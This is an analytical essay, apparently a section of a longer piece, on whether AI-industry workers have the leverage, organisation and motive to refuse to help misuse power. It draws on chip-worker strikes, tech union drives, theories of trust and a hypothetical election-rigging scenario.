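South Korea's chip workers have made demands that were plainly for their own benefit, and have sometimes won them. SK Hynix makes much of the high-speed memory that AI processors need, and its profits rose sharply as companies bought more of these processors. In September 2025, after its unions threatened to strike, the company removed the cap on annual bonuses and agreed to spend 10 per cent of its operating profit on them. Korean newspapers estimated the bonuses would be worth about 100 million won, or roughly $70,000, to each employee. About 95 per cent of the union members who voted approved the deal.

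Workers at Samsung, SK Hynix's larger rival, had been less successful. In July 2024, they held the company's first strike, demanding higher pay and a clearer bonus system. The union said about 6,500 people joined, but Samsung said the strike did not affect production, and the strikers returned to work after about four weeks without a deal. Much of a chip factory runs automatically, so a few thousand people can leave without stopping it immediately. After the SK Hynix agreement, Samsung's unions demanded a better bonus system too.

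AI researchers can often get more money without a union because they have enough market power to bargain individually by threatening to leave. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive said he was exaggerating. That August, OpenAI gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. This bargaining power may be one reason why AI workers' collective campaigns have been about things other than money, so the campaigns don't show that they care less about money than chip workers do.

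People with easily replaceable skills have much less power, even when they work on the same products. *WIRED* reported in September 2025 that the contractor GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people during a dispute over pay and conditions. These workers had evaluated and improved the answers of Google's AI systems. Some of them believed the company was punishing workers for complaining.

In September 2026, about 14,000 security guards in California voted to let their union call a strike, but did not commit it to one. They work for contractors such as Allied Universal at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that the vote followed about five months of negotiations and that the guards wanted higher wages, better healthcare and more training.

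The guards' dispute had already disrupted Anthropic slightly. A week before the vote, Allied Universal warned of a strike, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days. The union said it had not threatened to strike on those days. Researchers can do much of their work at home, so the guards probably have less leverage over the AI companies than one would expect from their numbers. But the companies still need them, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have received threats against their staff.

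### Which actions changed a decision?

The table sorts the main episodes by demand and result. "Mixed" means that the benefits to the workers and to other people are hard to separate.

| Episode | Demand | People involved | Pressure | Did it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Broad | About 4,000 | Letter and resignations | Yes, but Google later dropped its promise |
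| OpenAI, 2023 | Mixed | More than 700 | Threat to leave | Yes |
| Google sit-ins, 2024 | Broad | Dozens | Occupying offices | No |
| Samsung, 2024 | Sectional | About 6,500 | Strike | Not at the time |
| SK Hynix, 2025 | Sectional | Unionised staff | Threat to strike | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Broad | A small minority | Protests alongside press reports | Partly, and the press reports probably mattered more |
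| Pentagon letters, 2026 | Broad | Up to about 1,000 per letter | Letters, a court brief and a resignation | No |
| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | Mainly broad | About 1,000 or 1,200 eligible | Request for recognition | Not yet, apart from the talks |
| Liguori, 2026 | Broad | One, with support from colleagues | Resignation and publicity | Yes on the gag clause, no on the contracts |
| Security guards, 2026 | Sectional | About 14,000 | Strike vote | Undecided at the time of the vote |

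The two clearest victories, at OpenAI and SK Hynix, came when workers threatened to withhold labour that the company badly needed. In both cases, the workers expected to gain financially if they won. No group of AI researchers has yet made a threat on that scale purely for other people's benefit. The Pentagon letters therefore show that petitions were too weak to stop the contracts, but not what would have happened if 700 people had threatened to leave Google.

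The record is also incomplete, because companies rarely announce that they dropped a project after staff objected privately. It omits researchers who quietly refuse an assignment or turn down a job at a company whose work they dislike.

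## Whether the public can rely on a few AI workers

People often rely on others they do not trust. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, gives the example of shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves. They may have to keep buying there. They can count on the shopkeeper to protect his profits and on the poisoner to fear the security guards without trusting either of them. To trust the shopkeeper, they must also count on his good will. In Baier's account, trusting people means giving them the power to harm you and expecting them not to use it.

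The political scientist Russell Hardin based trust on self-interest instead. In *Internet Capital* (2004), he wrote that I trust you when we regularly do things for each other and you want the relationship to continue. You then have a reason of your own to look after my interests, which he called "encapsulated interest". He added that nobody can have such a relationship with vast numbers of people.

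By this definition, the public can hardly trust AI workers. An engineer at an AI company has no dealings with most of the people her work affects, so she would lose no relationship by letting them down. But she has continuing relationships with her managers, colleagues and investors, and good reason to put their interests first.

Hardin accepted that moral commitment can also make people reliable, though he thought this less common. At most about 6 per cent of the Gdańsk shipyard's workers stayed on strike for other workplaces that first night, which supports his view. Hardin also asked who would sell a house for twenty years of monthly payments if no court would enforce the contract. A public that relied on AI engineers to protect its elections would be taking a bigger risk than that seller and would have no contract.

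### What would have to be true

The public could still rely on AI workers without trusting them in either sense, provided that they would in fact refuse to help someone misuse power. This requires six things:

- a few AI workers will be hard to replace
- they will see a misuse of power in time
- they can act together
- they will prefer the public's interest to a separate settlement
- they will judge that interest correctly
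- they can win before someone replaces them.

If each of these had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the others were, all six would be true only about 26 per cent of the time. That may be too pessimistic, because an official who fears a refusal may never make the request, and a refusal that fails can still warn everyone else. But anyone who wants to rely on AI workers alone needs all six to be very likely.

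### Scarcity and substitution

DeepMind's staff have good reasons to think they would be hard to replace. They told Steinhorn that models now change so quickly that a new researcher's training could be out of date before it ended. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned over Google's military contracts, said that people must constantly maintain Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, so the companies "cannot afford strikes". People this scarce may need little legal protection, because if one company fires them, a rival will hire them. OpenAI's staff were in this position in 2023, when Microsoft offered them all jobs.

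JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who spent years trying to unionise the technology industry, are much less confident. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, an interview with Blanc (2026), they say that technology workers used to have a lot of individual bargaining power because they could easily find another job. But in 2022, rising interest rates made companies less generous. Executives were also tired of their employees' activism, and laid off people such as AI ethics staff partly to regain control. The introduction to a later version, Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), attributes the recent loss of leverage to AI in particular.

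Tan and Redwine's more important point is that many technology workers build products that will earn money later, so a strike does little harm to current profits. Technology staff at the *New York Times* struck on the day of a presidential election, when the paper needed them most. They were well organised and many of them took part, but nothing major broke.

The two accounts partly concern different people, since DeepMind's researchers are far scarcer than the average programmer. But Tan and Redwine's point about timing applies even more to researchers than to other staff. If every researcher at an AI company walked out tonight, its existing models would still work tomorrow. The company would suffer mainly by falling behind its rivals, which could frighten its investors within weeks. An official who wanted to use an existing model next month would have much less to worry about, and would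 depend more on the staff who adapt the model to his purpose and keep it running. Tan and Redwine consider the big cloud companies critical to the AI industry, but think organising one for union recognition would take a decade or more.

AI can also replace the people who build it. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable. They may not have long to form one. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, in 2026. The American government needed years to train new air traffic controllers, but once an AI system can do an engineer's job, a company can run as many copies as its computers allow.

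An AI worker would be less able than a human to refuse. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI’s Picket Line?* (2026) argues that AIs would find it harder than human staff to gain leverage over a company, even if they became as important to it. Developers could train their systems to reject requests to subvert an election, but the developers would decide what the systems rejected and could change their minds.

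### Seeing the misuse in time

During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped to enrich uranium for the atomic bomb. Most of them could not have objected to the bomb, because they found out what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima.

AI work is well suited to the same kind of secrecy because one improvement can serve many purposes. An engineer who makes a model better at matching names with addresses may be helping a charity send letters or an official remove opponents from the electoral register, and the work looks the same to her in both cases. If the customer is a military or intelligence agency, only staff with security clearances may know what it does with the model, and they could go to prison for telling their colleagues.

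Liguori argues that AI regulation can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does. This is convincing about what the systems can do. A researcher may well know months before any regulator that a new model can find weaknesses in voting software, but she is much less likely to know who is using it for that.

### Acting together

AI workers start with little organisation. Steinhorn cites official American figures showing that 3.7 per cent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10 per cent in other jobs. Redwine thinks organising in the industry reached its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, and says most of the new organising is about AI. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI and immigration enforcement are giving employees new reasons to join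 unions.

If workers are not organised, an engineer who refuses to do something may lose her job while a colleague does it instead, and the public gains nothing. Hardin quotes the philosopher David Hume, who said that he would be the "cully", or dupe, of his own integrity if he alone showed restraint while everyone else did as they liked.

The best reply is that AI companies' research teams are small and close-knit, so they can organise quickly. OpenAI's staff did so in a few days without a union. But Baier points out that trust helps conspiracy as well as justice, and a close-knit staff devoted to its founder might help him misuse power. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at Anthropic were "Dario-pilled", meaning that they blindly followed its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A competitor's employee is not a neutral judge, but the danger exists at any company whose staff see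 its leaders as the good side in a race.

Unity inside one company may not be enough either. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, its competitors signed. *Unions for AI safety?*, an online proposal for a union of AI workers, points out that unions often bargain with several companies at once and could coordinate a slowdown across all of them. No union of AI researchers yet exists on that scale.

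### Money and conscience

Jacob Coxon gave up a lot of money to leave Anthropic in September 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he resigned after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He could therefore say that he had nothing to gain by exaggerating the company's value. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares first. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so the loss did not ruin him, but his choice is good evidence that some AI workers will give up money for their principles.

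Workers who own shares in their company have a financial reason not to cause trouble, and that reason is stronger when they can soon sell the shares. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares on the stock market. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $5 million. If her company turns down a contract and loses 2 per cent of its value, standing by her principles costs her $100,000, which she might accept. If the government retaliates and the company loses 40 per cent, it costs her $2 million.

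Wealth can also make people braver. An engineer with millions in the bank can afford to lose her job more easily than a Gdańsk shipyard worker could, and many AI researchers say they chose the work for ethical reasons. High pay probably makes individual resignations easier but a large collective sacrifice harder, because a large group will include plenty of people who joined for the money.

Readers of *Unions for AI safety?* also objected that researchers may want AI to develop faster than their managers do, because they find the work exciting or own shares, and that some had left Google because they thought it too cautious. The proposal's supporters answered that unions have long slowed work down to make it safer. The objectors replied that workers mostly do this to protect themselves, and less often over matters such as air pollution that don't directly affect their work. Sydney's builders'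 labourers were an exception, but the objectors are probably right about the usual pattern.

That pattern gives some reason for hope about the risk that AI kills everyone, because the engineers would die too. It gives much less hope about other dangers. For example, a well-paid engineer might live comfortably under a government that had stopped holding fair elections.

Employers also choose who gets the key jobs. One reader warned that companies might stop hiring people who seemed likely to slow them down. In Northern Ireland, past hiring had determined who controlled the power stations in 1974. A government that planned to misuse AI could ask for loyal engineers years in advance.

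### Who asked them to judge?

Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents only asked him to look after the child. AI workers who used their leverage to impose their own idea of a good society would be making the same mistake on a much larger scale, and voters have not asked them to look after anything.

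Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related criticism of AI companies that race ahead because they see themselves as the good guys. He suggests that both sides in a typical conflict may have equally good reasons to think they are right, so he favours methods that would still be acceptable if everyone used them. He borrows a distinction from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that argument favours people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. By that standard, a strike by workers in key positions is closer to violence than to argument, even if nobody gets hurt, since it worked for the Ulster Workers' Council as well as for the shipyard workers in Gdańsk.

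AI workers can reply that refusing to do something needs less of a mandate than forcing others to do it. If an engineer won't build a surveillance system, the government can look for someone else. But if she and her colleagues are irreplaceable, their refusal becomes a veto, which they might use against a policy that most voters had chosen.

AI workers have a much better case for refusing when they are asked to help undermine how voters choose. Engineers who refuse to help cancel an election don't have to know who ought to win, and voters can still overrule them afterwards on everything else. Sincere people disagree about whether most other requests, such as work on a military contract or a system for deporting migrants, serve the public interest, and AI workers have no special authority to settle the disagreement.

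### Quitting or staying

In November 2026, Scott Alexander started an argument about what AI workers should do if they think their employer's work could kill everyone. He opposed a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the position as saying that concerned employees should quit, whatever their role and however much better their company is than its rivals.

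Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause in AI development but doubts it will happen. He thinks that if the race continues, the world will need companies that take the danger seriously, and that these companies would lose ground if they stopped alone. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about quitting, calls this Alexander's strongest point. Buterin objects that the plan amounts to accelerating because "we are the good guys". Alexander replied that he would most like everyone to agree to a pause and, failing that, the most safety-minded companies to pause (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

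Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, applies similar reasoning to individual safety researchers, arguing that if one leaves, an equally talented person who cares less about the danger will take the job. A reader objected that some of these jobs stay empty or go to weaker candidates. The reader added that if replacements were just as good, a researcher could leave with a clear conscience and do something useful elsewhere. Halberstadt answered that the replacement would be as talented but would work on what the employer wanted, such as getting the next product ready.

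The main argument for quitting is that people notice. Coxon warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, but Coxon reached far more people. According to Axios, his post had more than 115 million views within days. Leaving is also easy to verify, whereas someone who stays to influence the company from inside may be doing so or may only be telling himself that while keeping his salary.

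Workers who want to use a strategic position have another reason to stay, because they lose that position when they leave. OpenAI's staff won in 2023 by threatening to quit, and never had to do it. Halberstadt argues that a resignation has more effect if employees coordinate it. He also advises people to announce in advance what would make them leave, so that their friends can hold them to it.

Some people recommend a middle course, in which employees stay but openly refuse the work they object to and make the company decide whether to fire them. This would protect their leverage if many of them did it, but a company could easily move a single employee to a job where she had nothing important to refuse. Someone acting alone will therefore usually do more by leaving publicly, while people who can act together should first threaten to leave.

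### Five hundred engineers

Suppose a president faces an election in six months and expects to lose. He wants an AI system that will find pretexts for removing his opponents' supporters from the electoral register. Only 500 engineers, all at one AI company, could build it in time, and he needs just 50 of them. The company tells all 500 what the system is for and offers each a $2 million bonus.

To stop the president, at least 451 engineers must refuse. If the same share held out as in Gdańsk on the first night, only about 30 would refuse. If they were as united as OpenAI's staff in 2023, when about 91 per cent signed the threat to leave, about 45 would still be willing to work, just short of the number the president needs. But OpenAI's staff stood to gain financially from winning, whereas these engineers would each give up $2 million. The company could also offer money only to the 50 engineers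 it needed, paying them $20 million each from the $1 billion it had set aside for 500 bonuses.

The engineers would have one selfish reason to refuse. If the plan failed, the next government might prosecute them, and a president who cheats voters may also break his promises to engineers. In Poland, some strikers stayed on strike because they had similar doubts about the government's promises. Judging by history, though, the president would probably still find the 50 engineers he needs.

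Now suppose the engineers belong to a committee with data-centre technicians, electricity workers and the clerks who maintain the electoral register, and none of them will settle separately. Fifty willing engineers would no longer be enough, because the system also needs power, servers and someone to act on its results. The president would have to win over several groups, most of whom he has offered nothing. The committee would probably help a great deal, provided it already existed, like the pact between Gdańsk's shipyard and transport workers. American engineers would also face the legal ban on most secondary boycotts.

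**With a public vote.** Suppose instead that the president has already lost the election and wants the engineers to help him stay in office. They no longer have to guess what voters want. In January 2021, Donald Trump considered making Jeffrey Clark acting attorney general. Clark wanted the Justice Department to tell Georgia's legislature that the department had serious concerns about the state's election, which Trump had lost. The department's senior officials told Trump that they would resign together if he appointed Clark, and he dropped the plan. A clear result probably makes such unity easier, but a ruler willing to jail the people who refuse to help him can still ignore the vote, as Nigeria's oil workers found in 1994.

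If the project is secret and the company tells the engineers that they are building a tool to detect identity fraud, most will have no reason to refuse. The president will probably succeed unless one of the few people who know the truth tells the others or the press. Google's staff could protest against Project Maven only after they found out about it. A bonus of $2 million for routine work might make the engineers suspicious, so a careful president would pay them less.

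**With a ready substitute.** In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left their jobs, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor that evening. If an AI system could do the engineers' work, the president would need no engineers, and even a unanimous refusal would not stop him. A refusal could still do some good. The refusals in 1973 caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept another prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. But the outcry helped because Congress and the courts could still act against him.

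### Depending on them less

Engineers who discover such a plan need a safe way to report it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. These are risks of events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so removing voters from a register would probably not count. The state's general employment law protects people who report lawbreaking to the authorities, but an engineer may not know whether what she has seen is illegal. If the work is a government secret, she would need to be able to tell someone who has a security clearance and does not answer to the president. Clear rules about what staff may tell outside evaluators would also help, since OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed in October 2026 still disagree about this.

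A right to refuse unlawful work would be easier to defend than the right to refuse on moral grounds that DeepMind's union organisers want, because elected legislators passed the laws that workers would be upholding. A right to refuse on moral grounds would protect more people's consciences, but it would also let staff obstruct policies that voters chose. California already forbids employers to punish workers who refuse to break the law. But when one engineer refuses, a manager can quietly ask another, so the right would protect the public better if companies had to report each refusal to an outside body.

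AI workers would also be harder to buy off separately if they belonged to wider unions. DeepMind's campaign has this advantage because the Communication Workers Union also represents postal and telecoms workers. One reader of *Unions for AI safety?* suggested involving chip-industry workers, cleaners and office staff, who could put pressure on an AI company even if its researchers would not. A wider union would give outsiders some say over how researchers used their leverage, but it would not guarantee that they used it to protect democracy. Even Solidarity later backed a government that weakened Poland's courts.

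Outside oversight would reduce the need for heroism. Hardin notes that people often depend on experts whose competence they cannot judge, so they have a third party, such as a professional body, vouch for those experts. Inspectors with access to an AI company's records could check what its government customers were doing with its systems, so the public would not have to wait for an engineer to notice misuse. Courts could then punish anyone who took part. That would make engineers more reliable without making them more trustworthy, because having power over people is different from trusting them, as Farrell (2004) explains in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*.

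The threat of punishment is weaker if the president can pardon the engineers, and inspections are useless if he appoints the inspectors. At least some of the overseers would therefore have to answer to the legislature, the courts or an independent election authority. If the company also needed these overseers' approval before using AI to change the electoral register, the president could no longer get what he wanted by paying 50 engineers.
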